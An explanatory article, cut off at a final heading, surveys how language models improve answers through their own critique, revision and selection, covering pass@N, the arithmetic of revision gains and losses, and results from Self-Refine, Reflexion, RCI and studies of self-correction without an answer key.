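# Self-improvement of language models through self-feedback and self-discrimination: methods and reported gains

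## What does it mean for a model to improve its answers by its own judgment?

In research on large language models, self-improvement refers to methods that use a model's judgments of its own output to get better output. A language model is a program that continues text, and it answers a question by writing the text that follows it. It can also take its own answers as input and criticize them, correct them, or judge which of two is better. The simplest methods need only a second prompt, while others change the model by training it on data made from its judgments.

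These methods are attractive partly because they cost less. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, point out that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may carry little information once a model is as good as its supervisors. The methods also assume that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is clearly true for some tasks. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Finding a solution can take a while, but anyone can check one in seconds. It is far less clear that checking is that much easier for a typical mathematics or programming problem.

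### Why repeated attempts differ

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random from them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) explains that low values favour the most likely tokens and high values spread the draws more widely. At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) notes that the model is then deterministic, so it solves a given problem either every time or never.

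When the temperature is above zero, an early sampled token can change how the model approaches a problem. One contest problem in the experiments by Wu and colleagues required counting the zeros of sin(7π sin 5x) between 0 and 2π. The model solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never solved it at 0.9.

This randomness makes two measures of accuracy necessary. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and

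pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

The difference can be very large for hard problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems that OpenAI's early Codex model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. By the formula, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct is about 84% for the second problem and only 5% for the third. With a hundred attempts, the chance for the third rises to 39%.

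Pass@N can't be calculated from the average pass@1 on a benchmark, because success rates can vary across problems. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A model with a 50% chance on every problem has the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is 99.9%. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate pass@N separately for each problem. They generate n attempts (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that N attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

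Pass@N is a ceiling because it assumes a perfect judge who picks out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used unit tests (small automatic checks that run the program) to choose among the attempts. When they instead chose the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, a crude measure of the model's confidence, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points compared with nearly 40 for the unit tests.

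Even the ceiling can overstate a model's ability. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 1,024 to 13,312, the model reached correct final answers to problems it had not solved before, but another model, GPT-5, checked the reasoning and judged these answers to be lucky guesses.

### Rewriting and choosing

A model can use its own judgment to improve its answers in two ways. The first is to criticise an answer and rewrite it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, divides this procedure into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. The model is called the generator when it produces answers, its criticism of its own output is called self-feedback, and the rewriting is called refinement. Some methods skip the written criticism and just ask the model for a better answer.

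The second is self-discrimination, in which the model generates several candidate answers and then, under a different prompt, picks one. It may judge candidates one at a time (pointwise), in pairs (pairwise) or several together (groupwise). A model that judges whether an answer is correct is called a verifier, even if it also wrote the answer.

Choosing and rewriting have different limits. Choosing can never do better than pass@N, because the correct answer must already be among the samples. Rewriting can produce a correct answer that none of the first attempts contained, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Both take extra computation, so Kamoi and colleagues argue that a method using several model calls should be compared with others that also use several. The usual comparison is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent final answer among many samples and doesn't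 require the model to criticize or judge them. A method that beats a single attempt but loses to a majority vote using the same amount of computation has not gained much from judgment.

### While answering, or in training

Either operation can run while the model is in use, improving one answer and leaving the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model on the results, which changes every later answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both uses with a coding agent. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Later, its developers gather the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them.

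Three kinds of training recur in this literature. The first, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model example answers and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those answers more probable. In the self-improving version, the examples are the model's own answers that passed a filter.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a better and a worse response to one prompt. The commonest method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a better response w and a worse response l it minimises

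−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model before training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the model comes to favour w over l more than the reference copy did.

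In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as a unit test, or from a reward model, which is a separate model that developers have trained on human preferences.

All of these normally need information from outside: human examples, human preferences or correct solutions. A self-improving method uses the model's own verdicts instead. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a single model as both generator and verifier. The generator writes several candidates for each prompt, and the verifier judges each candidate several times. A candidate counts as good if the share of "correct" verdicts reaches a threshold, say 60%, and as bad if the share of "incorrect" verdicts reaches it.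 The procedure discards the rest. A good and a bad candidate for the same prompt form a preference pair. If the verifier rejects a first version and accepts its revision, those two also form a pair.

### Where the feedback comes from

The judgment that drives an improvement can have four sources, and a gain means something different in each case.

| Source of feedback | Example | What a gain measures |
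|---|---|---|
| The model alone | A prompt to check the previous answer again | The model's own judgment |
| An answer key | Revising only the answers that differ from the known solution | The ability to succeed on a further try after news of failure |
| Tools or tests | Error messages from a program, search results | The tool's information and the model's use of it |
| Another model | A critique from a stronger model, a score from a reward model | In part, the other model's ability |

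A model can revise its answer with no outside information about whether the answer is right. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, and they call feedback from outside the model external feedback. Most readers would take "self-improvement" to mean only intrinsic self-correction.

The label covers much more than that, sometimes by explicit definition. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a loop that must run without continuing human annotation but may include teacher models, verifiers, critics and reward models. This is a reasonable way to define the boundaries of an engineering field, but under it a small model that learns from a much stronger one counts as improving itself.

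In other cases the outside help is in the details of the method. Kamoi and colleagues found that RCI, an early prompting method, checked responses against the correct answers and revised only the wrong ones. Reflexion generated feedback by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. RARR used a search engine to find and fix errors but gave the model no search results when it wrote the first draft, so part of the gain comes from access to search. All three methods can be useful, but RCI and Reflexion could not run as described on a question whose answer nobody knows.

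Training obscures the source further, because the answer key may have been applied months before anyone uses the model. STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", trains a model on its own written reasoning, but Tayal and colleagues note that it keeps only reasoning that ends in the correct answer. Other methods filter by majority vote or by the model's own verdict. A verifier can also depend on an answer key used in training. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained one to rank candidate solutions. It learned from solutions labelled right or wrong but needs no key at test time.

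Qi and colleagues compared training a model on its own verdicts with training it on an answer key, keeping everything else fixed. They used Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Accuracy began at 31.0%. One round of training raised it to 40.7% with the model's own verdicts and 46.6% with the key. Across more elaborate schedules, the best results were 44.8% and 53.3%, respectively. The model's own verdicts therefore improved accuracy, but by considerably less than the key did. With the larger 12B model and several turns of feedback, the two results were almost equal, at 52.8% and 53.6%, so the size of the gap depends on the model and the procedure.

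### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of test sets.

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, which Cobbe and colleagues released.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions at five levels of difficulty, scored by exact match of the final answer, according to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Many papers use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500.
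- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school contest with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is another school contest. Its February 2026 set has 33 problems, as *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, records.
- LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems graded by tests. Its maintainers keep adding new ones, *LiveCodeBench* (2024) explains, to limit contamination, meaning the presence of test problems in a model's training data.
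- AlpacaEval has 805 everyday instructions with no single right answer. A version of GPT-4 compares each response with one from a baseline model, and the score is the share of comparisons won.

AlpacaEval's judge tends to rate long answers higher, so a self-improvement method that mostly makes answers longer will look good on the original score. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. Their length-controlled version estimates what the score would be if both responses were equally long, and it narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

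The contests, by contrast, have very few problems. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and at 50% accuracy the standard error of a single run over 30 problems is about 9 points, so a gain of one or two problems on one run is almost no evidence of improvement. The contests have also become too easy for strong models. *MathArena* (2025), the paper on a site that tests models on recent contests, found that leading models scored well above the top 1% of human entrants in AIME and HMMT. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the site has since retired its competition benchmarks in favour of research mathematics. A method can show a large gain on these contests only if the model's starting score is low enough.

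### The accounting of revision

Revision corrects some wrong answers and makes some right ones wrong, and a single before-and-after score combines the two effects. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 models, measures them separately. The recovery rate r is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate h is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong.

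Suppose a model gets a fraction A of its questions right at first. Then a fraction 1 − A is wrong, and revision repairs a share r of those, which adds (1 − A)r to the accuracy. It also spoils a share h of the right answers, which takes away Ah. Answers that stay right or stay wrong change nothing. So

change in accuracy = (1 − A)r − Ah.

This is arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of questions with both scores recorded. For example, a reviser that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones adds 15 points and loses 1 at A = 50%, for a gain of 14 points. At A = 95%, it adds 1.5 points and loses 1.9, for a loss of 0.4.

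Setting the change to zero gives the break-even harm rate, h = r(1 − A)/A. Anything above it makes revision a net loss.

| Initial accuracy | Change with r = 30%, h = 2% | Break-even harm rate for r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +14.0 points | 30% |
| 75% | +6.0 points | 10% |
| 90% | +1.2 points | 3.3% |
| 95% | −0.4 points | 1.6% |

With these two rates, the gain disappears at an initial accuracy of 93.75%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses the condition as a ratio, in which the recovery rate must be more than A/(1 − A) times the harm rate. That factor is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if revision repairs every wrong answer.

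The table holds the rates constant to isolate the effect of A, but real rates vary with the model, the prompt, the questions and whatever information the reviser receives. Reitich gave two small models the same 500 arithmetic problems and let each see the other's worked solution before answering again. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After seeing Llama's solutions, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Most of Mistral's gain came from adopting the stronger model's work rather than revising its own.

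The formula also shows why an answer key makes revision look better than it is. If the procedure uses the key to leave correct answers alone, h is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Reitich applies this to results that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems. The model began with 191 right. Revision without a key lowered that to 183, so it spoiled at least 8 correct answers and possibly as many as 17. Revision with the key raised it to 195, and all four additional correct answers must be repairs because harm was impossible. On a yes-or-no question, learning from the key that the first answer was wrong also reveals the right one. And if a procedure makes up to N independent attempts, stopping when one matches the key, its score is pass@N, which requires no self-criticism.

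## How does a model critique and rewrite its own output, and what did that gain?

Self-Refine is the standard example of a model criticizing its own output and then rewriting it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Earlier methods usually involved training. Self-Correct, from 2022, trained a separate corrector for each task, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI used critiques and rewrites to make training data. Self-Refine needs only prompts, so anyone with access to a capable model can run it. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes it as test-time scaling, meaning it spends more computation on an answer without changing the model.

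### The loop

One model M does all the work, under three different prompts. Given a task x, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The generation prompt produces a first draft, y₀ = M(p_gen, x).
2. The feedback prompt produces a criticism of the current draft, fb_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t).
3. If the criticism or the number of rounds meets a stopping rule, the loop ends and returns the current draft.
4. Otherwise the refinement prompt produces a new draft, y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, y_t, fb_t), and the loop goes back to step 2.

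The prompts include a few worked examples. The feedback examples show criticism that identifies a specific fault and proposes a change. The refinement prompt also contains every earlier draft and criticism, which is meant to keep the model from repeating its mistakes. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. Four full rounds take nine model calls (one draft, four criticisms and four rewrites), and the refinement prompt gets longer with each round.

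One of their examples is a Python function that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. The first draft uses a loop that performs N additions. The model's feedback is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that a formula would be better. The second draft returns N(N + 1)/2, which takes three operations for any N. Because the feedback includes both the problem and the fix, the model has little left to work out when it rewrites the code.

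Later drafts aren't always better. When asked to invent an acronym for a title, the model scored each attempt from 1 to 5 on qualities such as spelling and pronunciation. In one run, its four attempts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For this task, the procedure therefore returned the highest-scoring draft instead of the last one, which adds self-discrimination to the rewriting.

### The reported gains

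Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks. Each cell in the table gives the result for the model's direct answer, then the result for Self-Refine.

| Task | What the number measures | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Share of comparisons won | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue response | Share of comparisons won | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
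| Acronym generation | Share of comparisons won | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability | Share of variables GPT-4 judged well named | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Code optimisation | Share of programs improved | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Constrained generation | Coverage of required keywords | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Share of problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

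The first three rows show how often the judge preferred each version in a direct comparison, not separate scores before and after refinement. On dialogue, the judge preferred GPT-4's refined response 74.6% of the time and its direct response 25.4% of the time. Subtracting one share from the other gives a "gain" of 49.2, but the refined responses won about 25 points more often than the roughly 50% expected if refinement made no difference. In the sentiment and acronym rows, the shares add up to less than 100 because the judge could declare a tie. GPT-4's two sentiment shares add up to 40, so neither version won in the other 60% of comparisons.

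Madaan and colleagues judged the outputs themselves in blind comparisons, using 150 examples for each of these three tasks. They preferred the refined dialogue response in 47.6% of cases and the direct one in 19.7%, and called the rest ties. For sentiment the figures were 75.0% and 21.4%, and for acronyms 44.6% and 12.2%. They also used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judges, and reported that its choices matched the human ones 82% of the time for sentiment, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms. The human results make it unlikely that the gains only reflect GPT-4's biases, although people who have built a method may recognise its output even in a blind test.

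Another problem with the acronym scores is that the GPT-4 judge's instructions listed the same four criteria that the model's feedback used to score drafts during refinement: ease of pronunciation, ease of spelling, relation to the title and positive connotation. Refinement thus steered the output towards the judge's criteria, which is useful if users share them but makes a win less surprising.

A model's scores for its own output can also become less accurate over repeated rounds of refinement. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4, on translation, constrained writing and mathematics. All six tended to favour their own output, and refinement made the text more fluent but increased this bias. A model's rising scores for its own drafts are therefore poor evidence that the drafts are improving. Xu and colleagues found that the bias was smaller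 in larger models and when models received accurate outside feedback.

The last three rows of the table use objective measures. Code optimisation improved by 4 to 9 points. Constrained generation, in which the model had to work a long list of keywords into its text, improved by 9 to 30 points, but Huang and colleagues later found that giving clearer instructions in the first prompt worked better than refinement. Mathematics scores barely changed, since 0.2 points is about three of the 1,319 problems in the test set.

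Self-Refine reported an average absolute improvement of about 20%. Averaging the 21 differences in the table gives 18.7 points, but this mixes margins of victory in preference comparisons with changes in measured performance. The average is 25.8 points for the three preference tasks and 9.2 for the three objective ones, or 3.5 if the constrained generation task is excluded. So there is fairly strong evidence that Self-Refine produced text that readers liked better, but much weaker evidence that it made models more capable.

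### Criticism or extra attempts?

Some of Self-Refine's gain might come just from trying again. To test this, Madaan and colleagues had the model rewrite its draft with only generic advice to improve it in one version, and with no feedback in another.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
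| Acronym generation | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback gave the best results each time, but its importance varied a lot. Sentiment reversal failed completely without feedback. On code, ChatGPT's direct answers scored 23.9. Rewriting without feedback raised the score to 24.8, generic feedback raised it to 26.0, and specific feedback raised it to 27.5. Making the feedback specific therefore accounted for less than half of the small improvement in code.

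Most of the benefit came early. Averaged over the three models, the code optimisation score rose from 22.0 to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 over three rounds, with nearly three-quarters of the gain in the first. Constrained generation improved more steadily, from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. A long keyword list gives the model many separate omissions to find, and each round can fix a few more.

Madaan and colleagues also compared Self-Refine with four independent ChatGPT samples on sentiment reversal and acronyms. The judge decided whether the one refined output beat all four samples, which is a demanding test because the best of four is usually better than a typical answer. The refined output won 40.1% of the comparisons and lost 6.1% on one task, and won 33.3% and lost 15.5% on the other, with the rest tied. This is good evidence that refinement did more than produce extra drafts on these two writing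 tasks. It doesn't establish the same for mathematics, where the natural comparison is with a majority vote, or for code, where one can run several candidates and keep the fastest.

### Where the loop broke down

Madaan and colleagues examined 70 cases from code optimisation and mathematics, half successes and half failures, to see why refinement failed. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. Only 6% of the failures, or about two cases, came from a bad rewrite in response to good feedback. In a third of the successes, the rewrite worked even though the feedback was partly wrong.

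The conclusion that rewriting rarely causes the failure fits code and mathematics better than dialogue. In a separate sample of dialogue, the feedback was incorrect in 25% of cases and too generic in 30%, but the rewriting step also failed to apply useful feedback in 25% of cases and introduced a new problem in 20%.

Refinement failed in mathematics because ChatGPT missed most of its own errors. Its feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, but 25.2% of its first answers were wrong. Even if all its objections to the other 6% were justified, it passed at least three-quarters of the wrong answers. A wrong solution can look consistent from line to line, and the mistake may be a single operation. Without a criticism to act on, the loop returned nearly all the answers unchanged, which is also why refinement did no harm.

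Madaan and colleagues then used the answer key to send only the wrong answers for revision. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9% for GPT-3.5, from 74.8% to 76.2% for ChatGPT and from 92.9% to 93.8% for GPT-4. They took this as a sign that outside signals could produce larger gains. But by these figures, the models corrected only about 13%, 6% and 13% of their wrong answers, respectively. The models had trouble noticing that an answer was wrong, and also had trouble finding the mistake once they had reason to look for it.

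The loop also needs a model that can follow its prompts. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote reasonable first drafts but was bad at giving feedback and rewriting. Asked to turn a positive restaurant review into a negative one, it began well, then returned empty feedback, and two rounds later produced a positive review of a Las Vegas hotel copied from the examples in the prompt. When ChatGPT did the feedback and rewriting instead, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from Vicuna's 24.2% to 40.5%, but ChatGPT working alone solved 74.8%. Most of the gain came from the stronger model, and starting from Vicuna's drafts seems to have lowered ChatGPT's accuracy.

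More recent tests separate finding a fault from fixing it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten items. When the models had to decide for themselves what to improve, five turns made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points to reach 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, lost 0.1 points. When the next prompt listed the checklist items the answer had missed, most of the larger models passed 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points to reach 98.4%. That list is close to a marking scheme, so these scores mainly measure how well a model follows detailed instructions. Still, the contrast is strong evidence that capable models could fix most of the faults they failed to find.

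Weaker models often can't fix the errors either. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, replaced the model's criticism with a program that correctly reported every remaining violation. In one of their three kinds of task, a text had to contain certain phrases and have an exact number of words, and the feedback stated how many words to add or remove. After up to eight revisions, average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%.

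Neither model size nor the quality of the first draft fully explained the results. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, while Qwen3 32B, four times larger, averaged 56.0%. When Llama and the similarly sized GLM-4 9B both revised GLM-4's drafts on the word-count task, Llama succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM-4 only 8.3%. Failing models often returned a text identical to one they had already produced, even though their context included the earlier drafts. Self-Refine retains this history to prevent such repetition. Removing it changed how often models produced a new text after repeating one, but had no consistent effect on final success.

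A similar threshold appears when feedback comes from another model. *FinLFQA* (2025) reports that self-feedback lowered the results of every model tested on long answers to financial questions. Feedback from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B helped the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 but not the 1-billion-parameter version, which apparently lacked the ability to use it.

### Reflexion and RCI

Two other methods from 2023 resemble Self-Refine but obtain more of their information from outside the model.

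In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent tries a task, learns whether it failed, writes a short note on what went wrong, and starts again with the note in its prompt. An actor makes the attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a self-reflection model writes the note from the score and the record of the attempt. The agent's memory usually holds one to three notes. Unlike Self-Refine, which edits a draft, Reflexion often begins a new attempt. In one example, an agent in a simulated house had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first and then failed to use the lamp. It wrote a note to find the lamp before the mug, and succeeded on the second attempt.

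The evaluator varied with the task:

- In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the environment signalled when a task was complete. A hand-written rule triggered reflection if the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. Over 12 rounds of trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.
- For HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the answer with the answer key after each trial, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. GPT-4 rose from 68% to 80% when it also had the relevant passages.
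- For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests, ran its code on them and reflected on the failures. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%.

Using the answer key inflates the HotPotQA gain, but Shinn and colleagues also tested a control in which the agent was shown its most recent attempt. Reflection improved accuracy by 8 points more than this control did, which suggests that the written reflection itself helped.

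The programming result is closer to self-improvement because the model wrote the tests, although running them still supplies information that the model didn't have. The method also depends on the quality of the tests. A program that passed all of the model's tests was wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval, but 16.3% of the time on MBPP, another set of Python problems. As a result, the agent often stopped with a faulty program on MBPP, and its score there fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

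In an experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems, reflection helped GPT-4 only when combined with tests. The model solved 60% of the problems directly, 60% with tests alone, and 68% with both tests and written reflection. With reflection alone it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept making harmful edits. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the drop is consistent with the model's unaided judgment being unreliable.

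Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI) has the simplest prompts. The model answers, is prompted to review its answer for problems, and is then prompted to improve the answer based on those problems. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, call this the explicit form. In the implicit form, the model updates its output without writing a criticism.

RCI was developed mainly for agents that click and type on simple web pages. The agent first writes a plan and revises it with explicit RCI. It then uses implicit RCI twice, first to fit each action to the page's current HTML and then to put the action into a format the computer can execute. A pattern-matching rule checks the format, and the model may try up to three times to pass. On simpler tasks, removing this last step cut the success rate by 60%. Much of the benefit on those tasks came from a mechanical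 check of the action's format, which didn't require the model to judge whether the action was wise.

For reasoning problems, Kim and colleagues allowed up to two rounds of critique and revision, stopping as soon as the answer matched the key. ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.95% to 85.43% with the key but fell to 72.83% without it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 64.56% to 68.11% with the key and fell to 46.06% without it. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the model criticizing correct answers. If revision corrected the same share of wrong GSM8K answers in both runs, it must have made about 16% of the initially correct answers wrong in the run without the key.

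On the same benchmark, ChatGPT accepted nearly everything with Self-Refine's prompts but objected to many correct answers with RCI's. RCI's instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some, which may explain part of the difference, though the two procedures also differed in their examples and in the form of the solutions.

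## Does self-correction work on reasoning problems when no answer key guides it?

RCI raised ChatGPT's scores when it used the answer key to choose which answers to revise, and lowered them when it didn't. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that this was a general problem with the early results. They objected that some studies had used the answer key, some had compared many model calls with a single call, and some had started from a poor first prompt. They ran a separate experiment for each objection.

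### Removing the answer key

The first experiment used the same kind of loop as RCI, with up to two rounds of review. One version used the answer key to determine when to stop, and the other left that decision to the model.

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA. To save money, the other models answered a random sample of 200 from each. The models also answered 100 HotpotQA questions without the relevant passages.

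| Model | Benchmark | First answer | With the key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
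| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | – | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | – | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | – | 37.5 | 36.5 |

No model did better after two rounds of review without the answer key, but the losses varied a lot. GPT-4 went from 191 correct GSM8K answers to 178, and Llama 2's drop in correct answers equaled a quarter of the whole sample. GPT-4 Turbo lost only three correct answers on 200 problems. When instead prompted just to verify its answer and explain, it lost one correct answer on GSM8K and one on CommonsenseQA. The experiment is strong evidence that review didn't help these models, but weaker evidence that it necessarily hurts.

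GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. The large drop on CommonsenseQA probably has a simpler cause. The wrong options look relevant to the question, so a prompt to find problems can easily push the model towards one.

An answer key helps especially on multiple-choice tests. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong first answer, guessing at random among the other four gives a 50% chance of finding the right one in two more tries. Such guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key. It would have raised GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached. GPT-4 may often have kept an answer after the key showed it was wrong.

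Small models gain little even when shown the correct answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of arithmetic and logic questions. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and its own faulty reasoning, and asked it to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points, though some of that gain may come from questions the model would have got right on a second attempt without a hint. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

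### Counting the model calls

The second experiment tested multi-agent debate, a 2023 method in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, and answer again. The original paper reported large gains on reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues used the same prompts, with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate, but tested all 1,319 GSM8K problems instead of the original 100. They compared debate with a majority vote over the same number of answers. A single answer was correct 76.7% of the time.

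| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

With nine answers each, the vote solved about 69 more problems than the debate. The second round of debate added nothing, while the vote kept improving. The comparison also favors debate, which uses more computation for the same number of answers because the copies have to read each other's answers as well as write their own.

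Debate beat a single answer by more than 6 points, which would look like a success if that were the only baseline. Huang and colleagues think the gain came from combining several answers, which a vote does with less computation, and not from criticism. They tested debate with only one model on one benchmark, but ordinary self-review compares even worse with voting when both use three model calls. One round of review lowered GPT-3.5's GSM8K score by 0.8 points, while a vote over three answers raised the score of a slightly older version by 5.8.

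### Improving the first prompt

For the third objection, Huang and colleagues returned to Self-Refine's constrained generation task. The original first prompt didn't clearly require the text to include all of the 20 to 30 given concepts. This requirement became clear only in the feedback prompt, which instructed the model to look for missing concepts.

In a repeat of the original procedure with a newer version of GPT-3.5, refinement raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt also told the model to include every concept, the first draft covered 81.8%, and refinement lowered this to 75.1%. One call with the clearer prompt therefore did about 20 percentage points better than seven calls with the original one.

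This result matters for any study whose second prompt has better instructions than the first. The revised answer may be better only because the second prompt explains the task more clearly or gives the model more space to reason.

Huang and colleagues also give an intuitive argument for why self-correction should fail, but it seems too strong. They argue that if a model is well trained and has a good prompt, its first answer should already be the best it can give, so a review prompt with no new information can only pull it away from that answer. Yet in their own voting experiment, the most frequent of nine answers was right much more often than a single answer. The model could therefore do better without outside information, but the review prompts didn't produce that improvement. Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning, and accept that models may be better at judging whether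 a response is inappropriate or has the wrong style.

### The conditions for success

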